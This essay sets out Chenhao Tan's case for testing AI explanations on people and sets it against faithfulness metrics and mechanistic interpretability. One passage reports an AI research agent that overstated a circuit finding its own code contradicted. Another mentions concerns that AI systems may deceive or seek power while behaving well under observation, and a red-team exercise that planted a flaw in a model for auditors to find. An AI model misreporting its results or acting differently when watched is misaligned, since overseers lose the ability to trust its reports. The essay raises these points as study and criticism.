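# Chenhao Tan on judging AI explanations by what they do for people

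## What an AI explanation is and how it can be tested

An AI explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular answer, such as why it rejected a loan application or marked a scan as cancerous. Researchers have built many methods for producing these explanations, but they disagree about how to judge them. Some judge an explanation by how accurately it describes the model, and others by whether it helps the reader understand more or make better decisions.

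Chenhao Tan, an associate professor of computer science at the University of Chicago, judges explanations by what they do for the reader. Tan leads the Chicago Human + AI Lab and studies human-AI decision making, in which a model offers a prediction and a person decides whether to follow it. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey Tan co-wrote, explains that full automation is often undesirable in courts and hospitals for safety, ethical and legal reasons, but that people working without help can be slow and inaccurate. According to a 2021 University of Chicago profile, *New Asst. Prof. Chenhao Tan Explores The Future of Human-Centered AI*, Tan hopes for systems that advise people on matters such as bail and medical treatment, and whose suggestions people can combine with their own expertise.

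Explanations are supposed to make that blending possible, but Tan's summary on the university's website is that current methods "fail to improve human-AI decision making". In *OpenHEXAI*, a software framework for running experiments on explanations, Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024), including Tan, write that proper evaluation "inevitably requires the involvement of human subjects". Tan also argues formally, with Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, that explanations cannot help people spot a model's errors without some assumption about what those people already know.

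### A hotel review with ten coloured words

Tan's group has often used the task of telling genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) took 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels from earlier work by Ott and colleagues. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers had written the other half about stays they only imagined. Lai and Tan trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. It gives each word a weight and labels a review genuine or deceptive according to the sum of its words' weights. It was right about 87% of the time on reviews it had not seen in training.

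The program explains a prediction by highlighting the ten words with the largest weights. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, show a review that opens by thanking the hotel for making Chicago "a wonderful stay". The classifier correctly labelled it deceptive. The program highlighted seven words in red, which the classifier associates with deception ("ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my" and "will"), and three in green, which it associates with genuineness ("on", "that" and "very").

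Most readers will find this list odd. Lai, Liu and Tan explain "Chicago" by saying that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. But that explanation comes from the researchers, and the highlighting shows only that the word counted toward the prediction.

An explanation of this kind is a feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its influence on the prediction. The features are words in a review, and might be income and age in a loan application. With the simple classifier, the scores come directly from its weights. Many models can't be explained this way. BERT, a neural network for text, reached almost 91% on the same task, but it has no list of word weights that shows the reasons for its predictions. For such models, researchers use post hoc explanation, which means explaining a trained model's prediction after the fact.

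LIME is a widely used post hoc method. It takes one review and makes many altered copies, for instance by deleting words. It runs the model on every copy and records how the output changes. Then it fits a small linear model to those results and uses its weights as the scores for the words. SHAP, another popular method, divides the prediction among the features using a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

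Both methods therefore describe the original model indirectly, and the description can be inaccurate. Attribution methods often identify different features as important, so *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME and two versions of SHAP on the same model. When two methods give conflicting explanations of one prediction, a user needs some way to tell which to believe.

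### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

The hotel review shows how much faithfulness and plausibility can differ. Highlighting "Chicago" is faithful, since the classifier puts a large weight on it, but rather implausible. Suppose a program instead highlighted "wonderful" and "gorgeous", which also appear in the review. Readers would find this plausible because fake reviews tend to gush, but it would be largely unfaithful, since neither word was among the ten the classifier weighted most heavily for that review.

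Careful designers can produce such explanations too. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component, trained on justifications that people wrote, writes a justification in plain language. The component learns to sound like a person giving reasons, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to the model's computation. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for it, and assumes the model used that reason. If the reason is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no reason at all.

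Asking people whether an explanation looks right is therefore a poor test of faithfulness. Comparing the highlighted words with words that human annotators marked as evidence is also a poor test. A match shows that the program and the annotators picked the same words, but the model may have relied on others. Testing faithfulness requires some experiment on the model.

### Scoring an explanation without people

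The usual experiment is to delete words and see what happens. If the highlighted words really drove the prediction, removing them should shake it, and keeping only those words should leave it more or less intact. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, turned this idea into two scores. Both start from the probability that the model gives to its own predicted label:

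- comprehensiveness = probability on the full text − probability with the highlighted words removed
- sufficiency = probability on the full text − probability on the highlighted words alone

In an invented example, a classifier gives a hotel review a 0.90 probability of being deceptive. Deleting the ten highlighted words lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Keeping only those ten words gives a probability of 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because a low figure means that the highlighted words alone keep the probability close to the original. Some papers, including *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020), subtract the loss from 1, so that 0.10 would become 0.90 and higher would be better.

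An attribution method scores every word, so researchers have to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues also averaged results over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. On a set of movie reviews, LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness, where higher is better, against 0.058 for a random ranking of words. It scored 0.093 for sufficiency, where lower is better, against 0.330 for the random ranking. By these measures, LIME had found words that mattered to the model.

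The scores take little computation and need no volunteers, but they are easy to misread because they depend on the model as well as the explanation. Carton and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and predicts no attack when given no text. For a harmless comment, an explanation containing no words gets a nearly perfect sufficiency score. Similarly, if the invented hotel classifier gave a blank page a 0.78 probability of being deceptive, highlighting nothing would score 0.12, almost as good as the 0.10 for the ten chosen words. Carton and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score against the model's output on empty input.

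They also applied the scores to words that people had marked as the evidence for a label, and these words often scored badly. In five of six datasets, their sufficiency was worse with RoBERTa, generally the most accurate model tested, than with much simpler models. A researcher who judged explanations by human markings could therefore rank the same explanations differently from one who used deletion scores.

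DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question, and later work has not settled which score to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, lists several ways to measure faithfulness and notes that they are not equivalent. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) is about the conflict between criteria, and still uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency as DeYoung and colleagues defined them.

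Even if the scores worked perfectly, neither would measure whether a reader could catch a wrong prediction, because neither formula includes the correct answer. If the review in the example were genuine and the classifier had wrongly given it a 0.90 probability of being deceptive, comprehensiveness would still be 0.55 and sufficiency 0.10. A traveller looking at the ten words might notice the mistake, or might find the colours persuasive and accept the prediction. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues point out that an explanation can be faithful to a flawed model.

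### With people or without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided tests into three kinds according to who takes part and what those people do. The field still uses this division.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its real users while they do their real task. If the system is for diagnosis, doctors diagnose patients with it, and the researcher checks whether they find more errors or reach better conclusions. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. In a test of this kind for hotel reviews, travellers might decide which reviews to believe before they book.

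Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task. Lay participants can replace experts, which makes the experiment cheaper and larger. They might choose the better of two explanations, guess the classifier's label from a highlighted review (forward simulation), or say which words would have to change for the label to flip.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a formal property as a substitute for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind properties such as sparsity, the use of only a few features. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also belong here, since a computer can calculate both scores without human help.

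Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests without people most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model, or the property the researcher wants to optimise. They say such tests may also be acceptable while a method is immature, or where experiments on people would be unethical. For the hotel highlights, the first condition would require evidence that readers judge reviews better when the highlights score higher. The inventor of a new attribution method could argue instead that the method is immature, but that is hard to argue for LIME, which dates from 2016.

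They also ask that a paper's claim match its test. Deletion scores are enough if a researcher claims only that the highlights track the classifier, but a claim that the highlights help travellers must be tested with travellers, or at least with people doing a similar task. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, make the standard depend on how the explanation is used. An engineer hunting for bugs may insist on faithfulness, while a layperson taking advice from a model may accept a less faithful explanation if it is shorter.

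Some studies do not fit neatly into one of the three kinds. Lai and Tan, for example, had online workers perform the classifier's real task of judging hotel reviews, but the workers were paid per review and were not planning a trip.

Most explainable AI methods are published without a test on the people they are meant for. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms that suggested a test with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included one. That figure is probably too low, because the search covered only titles and abstracts, and its list of phrases included "user test" and "human evaluation" but not "user study", a common name for such an experiment. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300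 papers from leading conferences, in which one paper in five included an evaluation with users.

The word "proxy" is confusing here because researchers use it for two different things. Doshi-Velez and Kim label functionally grounded evaluation "No humans, proxy tasks", where the proxy is a formal measure such as sparsity. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, use "proxy task" for an artificial exercise that people carry out. In their example, participants look at a photograph of a meal and predict what an AI will decide about its fat content. In the real task, participants judge the fat content themselves, with advice from the AI. Buçinca and colleagues note that their proxy task is closer to Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded evaluation.

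It is clearer to call a score computed without people a proxy metric, and to keep "proxy task" for the artificial exercise. Comprehensiveness is a proxy metric, while guessing the hotel classifier's label is a proxy task. A person can be very good at guessing the label without being any better at telling real reviews from fake ones. For example, a reader who has learned that "Chicago" pushes the classifier towards "deceptive" will predict that label correctly even when the classifier is wrong and the guest did stay at the hotel.

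## Tan's case that explanations must be tested on people

Tan and Tan's co-authors do not claim that faithfulness is worthless. Chen and colleagues assume that a useful explanation captures how the model works, but they write that faithfulness to the model alone "is insufficient to improve human understanding" of the task or of the model's errors. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues similarly call faithfulness necessary but say it does not guarantee that anyone can act on the explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) go further in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, describing properties like faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for better understanding.

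Ma and colleagues sound stricter when they write that proper evaluation "inevitably" involves human subjects. They argue that explainability depends on how people interpret an explanation, and that researchers have not agreed on objective metrics for it. But they note that an explanation's value varies with its use, and they built their framework only for joint decisions by a person and an AI, where a researcher can count the correct answers.

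Part of the disagreement is about what the word "explain" means. Feng and Tan (2022) write in *Pragmatic AI Explanations* that "to explain is to help the listener understand." By that definition, an explanation that helps nobody has failed, however accurate it is. In a Cambridge talk, *Towards Human-Centered Explanations of AI Predictions*, Tan (2023) described two steps: the AI's explanation and the person's interpretation of it. Deletion scores leave out the interpretation. Someone who defines explanation as an accurate description of a model can reject all this, so the formal argument in Chen and colleagues matters more, because it concerns what information an explanation can carry, whatever one calls it.

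### The task, the model and the model's errors

Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies that measured people's understanding of a model or a task, and sorted the measures under three concepts:

- The task decision boundary, *f*, is the true mapping from inputs to correct answers. For a hotel review, it gives whether the review is genuine or deceptive.
- The model decision boundary, *g*, is the mapping from inputs to the model's answers.
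- Model error, *z*, is whether the two differ on a given input. It equals 1 if *f*(X) ≠ *g*(X) and 0 if they match.

None of these depends on a person. But a person who reads a review also guesses the true label, the model's label and whether the model is wrong. Chen and colleagues write these guesses as *f*ᴴ, *g*ᴴ and *z*ᴴ, and they measure understanding by how close each guess is to the actual value. Because the guesses exist only in people's heads, they conclude that researchers need user studies to measure them.

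Which guess matters depends on the user. A doctor or a judge mainly wants the right answer. A rejected loan applicant may care more about what the model computes and whether it made a mistake, since a mistake could be grounds for an appeal. Developers look for errors so they can change the model.

The guesses draw on what Chen and colleagues call human intuition, which is whatever a person knows or believes about the task, right or wrong. In prostate cancer diagnosis, it might include knowing where the prostate lies on a scan and that dark areas can indicate a tumour. General abilities, such as telling red from green, do not count.

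How much intuition people have depends on the type of task. In an emulation task, such as deciding whether a customer's complaint about a parcel service is negative, people already know the right answers and the model imitates them. In a discovery task, such as spotting fake reviews or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, people do not reliably know the answers. Chen and colleagues treat emulation and discovery as two ends of a spectrum.

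When the program shows its prediction in an emulation task, the person already knows the answer and can see at once whether the prediction is wrong. In a discovery task, they don't have a known answer to check the prediction against. If there are only two labels, such as "deceptive" and "genuine" for a review, knowing that one is wrong means knowing that the other is right, so catching the model's error is as hard as solving the task.

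### What an explanation can add

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about explanations that a program derives from the model alone. LIME and SHAP are both of this kind.

According to Theorem 1, an explanation can improve a person's understanding of the model when the person does not see its prediction. Without an explanation, the person has only the review to go on when guessing the model's label. The explanation adds information about the model because the program computed it from the model.

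Theorem 2 states that when the person does see the prediction, an explanation can't improve their understanding of the task or of the model's errors beyond what the prediction gave them, unless one assumes something about their intuitions. In emulation tasks this is trivial, since the person already knows both the answer and the prediction. For discovery tasks, the proof relies on the explanation being computed from the model and the input. Anyone with the classifier and the review could compute the LIME scores without knowing whether the guest had stayed at the hotel, so given the model and the review, the scores add no information about the true label. Chen and colleagues also assume that the displayed prediction is the best the model can give, so the explanation can't contain a better answer.

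It follows that complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, is impossible in discovery tasks without some assumption about human intuition. A person who knows nothing about the task can do no better than accept every prediction, and the pair is then exactly as accurate as the AI.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts articles by topic but understands no human language. The program highlights "basketball" in an article the model has labelled as sports. The alien learns that the model associates this string of bits with the sports label, as Theorem 1 allows. But the alien doesn't know what sports are, so it can't tell whether the label is right or whether "basketball" was a good reason for it.

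Software developers are in a much better position, which is how Chen and colleagues account for the success of explanations in debugging. A developer who knows the true topics and sees from the highlights what the model relies on can work out where it goes wrong. Under Theorem 2, explanations should add nothing to topic sorting, which is an emulation task for people, but the theorem is about judging one article at a time. A developer wants to know how far a bug extends, and an explanation can help with that even when the error in front of them is obvious.

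For discovery tasks, Chen and colleagues suggest that explanations can bring out knowledge that people already have. People can judge relevance, for instance by deciding that race should play no part in predicting reoffending. They can also judge mechanism, so a person who believes that education lowers the risk of reoffending will distrust a model that treats a degree as a warning sign. In both cases, the person would have had no occasion to use this knowledge without the explanation.

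The hotel reviews show how intuition can mislead. Chen and colleagues say people recognise that "Chicago" should not count as a sign of deception, and so would doubt a prediction based on it. Yet a page later they use the same word as an example of a real clue that people fail to expect. A reader who followed the intuition would overrule the classifier for using good evidence. The second example suggests that explanations might also help by teaching people something new, but the reader would have to accept the clue and work out why it holds. The theorems establish that intuition is necessary for complementary performance, but not that it is enough, so whether a given group's intuitions help or hurt has to be tested empirically.

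### A test case: calibrated confidence

Confidence scores are a hard case for Theorem 2. The model produces them, and Chen and colleagues count them as explanations in their review of earlier studies. In a hypothetical example that is not from their paper, a model sorts 100 cases into two labels, with 95% confidence on half of them and 60% on the rest. The model is calibrated, meaning its predictions are right as often as its confidence indicates.

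| Confidence | Cases | Expected errors | Expected correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 22.5 | 77.5 |

A reader who sees only the labels knows at most that each has a 22.5% chance of being wrong. With the confidence scores, the reader can separate labels with a 5% risk of error from those with a 40% risk, and the second group contains eight out of every nine expected errors. Chen and colleagues state Theorem 2 in terms of correlation. Marking every case with 60% confidence as a likely error gives a correlation of about 0.42 with the actual errors, compared with zero for marking cases at random. Even the alien, which has no intuition about the task, could do this, so it seems to understand model error better with the scores than without them.

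The corollary still holds, though. If the reader overrules all 50 low-confidence predictions, 30 correct answers become 20 and accuracy drops from 77.5% to 67.5%. Overruling only some of them lowers accuracy less but never raises it, because each prediction is still more likely to be right than wrong. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) give the general rule that a simple cut-off is the best policy if a decision rests only on calibrated confidence. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, so the reader should accept all 100 predictions.

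To beat the model, the reader has to be right on more than 60% of the low-confidence cases. A reader who managed 70% would get 35 of them right and raise the total to 82.5%, but the extra five correct answers would come from the reader's own knowledge. The 72 participants in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) lacked that knowledge. They predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model whose confidence scores were well calibrated. Those who saw the scores followed the model more often when its confidence was high, as the designers wanted, but their final answers were no more accurate. The participants had been less accurate than the model at every confidence level, including the lowest.

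Chen and colleagues could also defend Theorem 2 itself. Calibration is a relation between the model's scores and the true answers, so nobody can establish it by examining the model alone. An overconfident model might display the same 95% and be wrong a third of the time. A reader who knows that the scores are calibrated therefore already knows something about *f*. This is a fair reply, but it uses "intuition" more broadly than the paper's examples do, which include anatomy and the meaning of words. A developer could simply tell a reader who knows nothing about the task that the scores are calibrated. The theorem is easiest to defend in a weaker form, in which the reader needs some information, from any source, linking the model to the truth.

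An AI's calibration also does not determine how much a person will benefit from it. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran a card game with 703 participants. Each saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could revise the guess after seeing an AI's confidence. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers varied which cards each group saw, which changed how well people's own confidence fitted with the AI's. A good fit meant that when both rose, the true probability did not fall. Among people whose first guess was poor, those in the groups with a better fit reached the best answer at least 15 percentage points more often. No test of the AI alone could have predicted that difference, because the AI was identical. The game used confidence scores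 rather than explanations of reasoning, but it supports Tan's general point that much depends on the person.

### What else the argument assumes

Chen and colleagues assume rational readers. Their theorems concern the most people could learn by properly using the available information, and the researchers acknowledge that they leave out psychological biases, such as trouble with numbers. Real readers may do worse, for instance by trusting a prediction more just because it comes with an explanation.

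Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal decision-maker who has all the input features and the prediction, and who knows exactly how these relate to the truth. They prove that an explanation has no value to this person, who could already extract everything in it. The alien, by contrast, gains nothing because it knows too little. Only people in between can benefit, such as a doctor who could have found the important detail in a long record but overlooked it. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations help such people by making information easier to use. If they are right, a theory about perfectly rational readers leaves out much of the reason for giving explanations.

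The theorems also treat cases one at a time, while people usually see many and learn from them. After seeing a thousand articles, the alien might have a decent idea of which strings go with the sports label. Chen and colleagues argue that the alien still couldn't do better than the model, because it would learn the model's mistakes too. Feedback on the true answers would remove that limit, but it would also give the alien information about *f*.

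The theorems also require that the explanation come from the model alone. They do not apply if, for example, a program shows a similar past review with its true label, because this gives the reader information about the task that the model's output did not contain.

Finally, the corollary is about accuracy, which is not always the goal. Suppose a calibrated model predicts "healthy" with 60% confidence, and a missed disease costs ten times as much as an unnecessary test. Skipping the test has an expected cost of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and ordering it has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Given the confidence score and the costs, someone with no medical knowledge could improve on the model's prediction by ordering the test.

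### Why human explanations are not the standard

Even if explanations must work with what people know, Tan advises against relying on human explanations of the right answers as the standard a program should match. In the Cambridge talk, Tan urged caution about using human explanations to evaluate or train models, even in emulation tasks, where people do know the answers.

Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, draws the reasons from psychology. One is that predicting is easier than explaining. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why. Another is that people are often wrong about their own reasoning. In admissions decisions, for example, people can cite legitimate information to justify a preference based on race. Everyday explanations are also incomplete. One dataset pairs the sentence "Men in green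 hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival" with the conclusion that men are attending a festival, and the recorded explanation is that the men are attending the festival.

The answers also depend on how researchers ask. One team asked people to explain why a review was positive by marking the most important words that would tell someone to see the film. Another team, also studying sentiment, asked for all the words that reflected it. Sometimes no highlighted word can show the reason for a label. Tan's lecture slides include the comment "Makes sense. Have a good one.", which people had labelled as free of personal attacks because it contains none.

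Tan adds that highlighted words are only evidence and do not show how that evidence leads to the label. The ten coloured words in the hotel review have the same shortcoming. Tan still thinks human explanations can be useful if researchers first study what they contain, but objects to treating them as correct answers on a leaderboard. In Tan's view, an explanation should help people but need not resemble what they would say.

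### What Chen and colleagues recommend

Chen and colleagues ask researchers to state which intuitions they expect an explanation to work with, and then to control or measure them. They consider "explanations improve decisions" too vague a hypothesis, because the result may not carry over to people with different knowledge. In their experiment on predicting income, they asked participants what they believed about age and education, and hid the names of these features from another group to remove such beliefs.

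Guo and colleagues offer another way to measure what people bring. They first calculate how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the available information, which requires data but no participants. They then collect people's decisions without the explanation to see how much of that gain people already achieve. Finally, they test the explanation. If the first two steps show little room for improvement, a researcher can skip an expensive experiment that was bound to fail. Calculations without people can rule out an explanation, but only the final test shows whether it helps.

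Chen and colleagues acknowledge a danger in designing for intuition. A developer who knows what people find convincing could use that knowledge to make them follow the model whether or not it is right, and those people would then take on the model's biases too.

Their other recommendation is to include information about the task and the model's errors in the explanation. The simplest version is to report how often the model is wrong on a set of cases with known answers. For the hotel reviews, they suggest a note that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. The figure is hypothetical, but a traveller could use such a note to judge how far to trust a prediction that relies on "Chicago", which they couldn't do from the coloured word alone.

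## The case for judging explanations against the model

Chen and colleagues had in mind a person deciding whether to follow a prediction. Many other researchers want to know what happens inside the model. They treat an explanation as a claim that may be true or false, and they test it with experiments on the model, whether or not it helps a reader. They did not develop this view as a reply to Tan.

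### How mechanistic interpretability tests a claim

The view is strongest in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network by identifying the internal parts and computations behind its behaviour. LIME estimates which words mattered for one hotel review without looking inside the classifier, whereas mechanistic researchers look inside the network and try to find the procedure it uses for a whole class of inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps: split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. They complain that researchers often skip the test and treat a hypothesis as a conclusion.

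In a well-known example, the language model GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers traced this ability to a circuit, a small part of the network made up of 26 attention heads, which are units that move information between positions in the text. Some heads detect the name that appears twice, some suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the end.

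To test a claimed circuit, researchers leave it running and disable the rest of the network. They usually do this by replacing the outputs of all the other parts with reference values, for example from unrelated sentences. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give two scores:

- sufficiency = average performance with everything outside the circuit replaced ÷ average performance of the full model
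- necessity = 1 − (average performance with the circuit replaced ÷ average performance of the full model)

For the example sentence, performance could be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose this lead averages 4.0 in the full model and 3.4 when only the circuit is active. The circuit then recovers 3.4 ÷ 4.0 = 85% of the original performance, which is its sufficiency. If replacing the circuit cuts the lead to 1.0, necessity is 1 − 1.0 ÷ 4.0 = 75%. Unlike the sufficiency score DeYoung and colleagues use, this one is calculated by removing parts of the network instead of words, and higher is better.

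Such a test can refute a confident report. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which Tan co-wrote, describes an AI agent that was looking for this same circuit. The agent reported a result that "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but its own code showed that the circuit kept −4.2% of the original performance. With a full lead of 4.0, the circuit's lead would be about −0.17, slightly favouring the wrong name. Another agent-made circuit was supposed to explain how a model handles unanswerable questions, but disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling randomly chosen parts.

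A good score is less conclusive than a bad one. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that the score depends on how the rest of the network is disabled, and that a circuit can match the model on average while matching individual cases badly. For example, if the full model has leads of 8 and 0 on two sentences and the circuit has leads of 4 and 4, the circuit recovers 100% of the average lead but is off by 4 on each sentence.

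In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) want an explanation to match more than a model's outputs. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers and take the remainder, as on a clock face. It used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Someone who said that the network adds as people do would predict all its answers but be wrong about how it gets them.

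### People can believe false explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They say people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

They also reject the accuracy of people's decisions as evidence of faithfulness. In their invented example, a program supposedly highlights the words that mattered to a model. It actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights more, so they make better decisions, even though they have learned nothing true about how the model works.

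Trained observers can be misled too. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which people read texts that strongly activated one direction in BERT's internal representations, then said what they thought the direction stood for. Their answers changed dramatically depending on which dataset the texts came from.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen with a hypothetical translation model. In its training data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. One of the model's neurons activates before it chooses the masculine Spanish word for "the". A reader might conclude that the model assumes doctors are men, but the neuron could equally be detecting that the person is male. Asking more readers would not settle which explanation is right. Only testing the model on sentences that separate the two, such as one about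 a female doctor, can do that.

Tan's side can accept much of this, because measuring whether people make better decisions is different from asking whether they like an explanation. The punctuation example is harder to dismiss because the decisions do improve. But to highlight punctuation at the right times, the program needs information about when the model is wrong, and therefore about the correct answers, which puts it outside the conditions of Theorem 2. A plain warning that the model is probably wrong would help users just as much without misleading them.

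Researchers could also expose the false highlights with a better user study, in which they ask participants what the model would answer if someone deleted a highlighted word. Participants who believed the highlights would often guess wrong. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the program improves people's understanding of the model's errors but damages their understanding of the model, and researchers have to measure both to notice this.

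Jacovi and Goldberg are right that better decisions do not prove faithfulness, but they accept that user performance matters for judging usefulness. They also think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, and ask for a standard for deciding when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. Setting that standard requires knowing what the explanation is for. When it is for a person, a test on the model alone can't determine how much faithfulness is enough.

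### Some explanations have no lay reader

Much of the work on large language models has a different motive, which Dario Amodei sets out in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI systems could learn to deceive people or seek power. Behaviour is poor evidence of whether a system is deceptive, because a deceptive system may behave well while someone is watching. Amodei compares testing for deception by talking to the model to asking people whether they are terrorists. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan of the model's internals that reveals such problems.

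Other uses involve even less reading. Researchers can edit a model, changing its weights to remove or correct something it has learned, or steer it, changing its internal activity while it runs. Steering can use features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts. Anthropic once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside one of its models, which then kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering can also fail. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers found using chat conversations and that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Success and failure are both visible in the model's output, so a study with online workers would have added nothing to either result.

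Auditing is different because auditors also read explanations, though they are not laypeople. Amodei's own evidence comes from an exercise at Anthropic in which a "red team" deliberately put a flaw into a model and several "blue teams" of people tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation. To find out how much the tools helped, researchers would have to compare teams with the tools to similar teams without them, which is the kind of experiment Tan recommends.

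Chen and colleagues' theory already accounts for expert readers, since it allows explanations to help developers debug. Their argument has little force against editing and steering, where the model's behaviour shows whether the change worked and success doesn't depend on anyone's understanding.

### There are too many explanations to check by hand

Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used an AI system to label them. Spending one minute on each label would take a person 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

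AI agents now design experiments as well as write labels. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that designs its own experiments to work out what each part of a circuit does. It used its tools 6,382 times during the study. The researchers call human evaluation a bottleneck and therefore impractical for automated research.

They first tried comparing the agent's explanations with those that human experts had published for six circuits. The agent did fairly well, but the comparison was unreliable. The experts were not always right. One attention head was supposed to attend to the previous word, but in a test on 150 texts, it attended most strongly to that word only 42% of the time. The model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, could also reproduce the circuit for the Mary and John sentence from memory, so a correct answer did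 not prove that the agent had worked it out.

Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative that checks the agent's work against the model itself, without using people or published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers measured the effect of swapping each pair, then checked whether the heads the agent had grouped together were interchangeable. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 across five tasks, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged close to zero on most tasks. The researchers call this a proof of concept. It tests only the grouping, so an agent that grouped the right heads but misdescribed their job would still score well.

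With 30 million labels, researchers have good reason not to test every explanation on people, but they can test a random sample. If people checked 400 of the labels and found 300 accurate, researchers could estimate that 75% of all the labels were accurate, give or take about four percentage points. A sample would probably miss a rare but dangerous mistake, which is a limitation for safety work. Automation also makes a proxy metric easier to apply, but under Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule, researchers should still validate the metric with people first.

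### A true account may be worth having anyway

The last argument is that knowledge has value before anyone finds a use for it. Sharkey and colleagues ask what biologists might learn from models that predict protein structure, and whether studying artificial networks could reveal general laws about minds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to explain neural networks for their own sake, and treat the tasks people use them for as secondary.

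The benefit can come later, as it did with induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it, so a model reading "A B … A" predicts "B". Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that this discovery directly influenced the design of Mamba, a later type of language model. A study of whether induction heads helped users make decisions would probably have found no benefit and been a poor guide to their importance.

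Feng and Tan could answer that explaining means helping a listener understand, and that scientists are listeners. The mechanistic researchers partly agree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation depends on what the interpreter already knows and wants to do, and they see a key role for research on human-computer interaction. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some practical goal. Chen and colleagues also use prediction of a model's answers to measure understanding of the model decision boundary.

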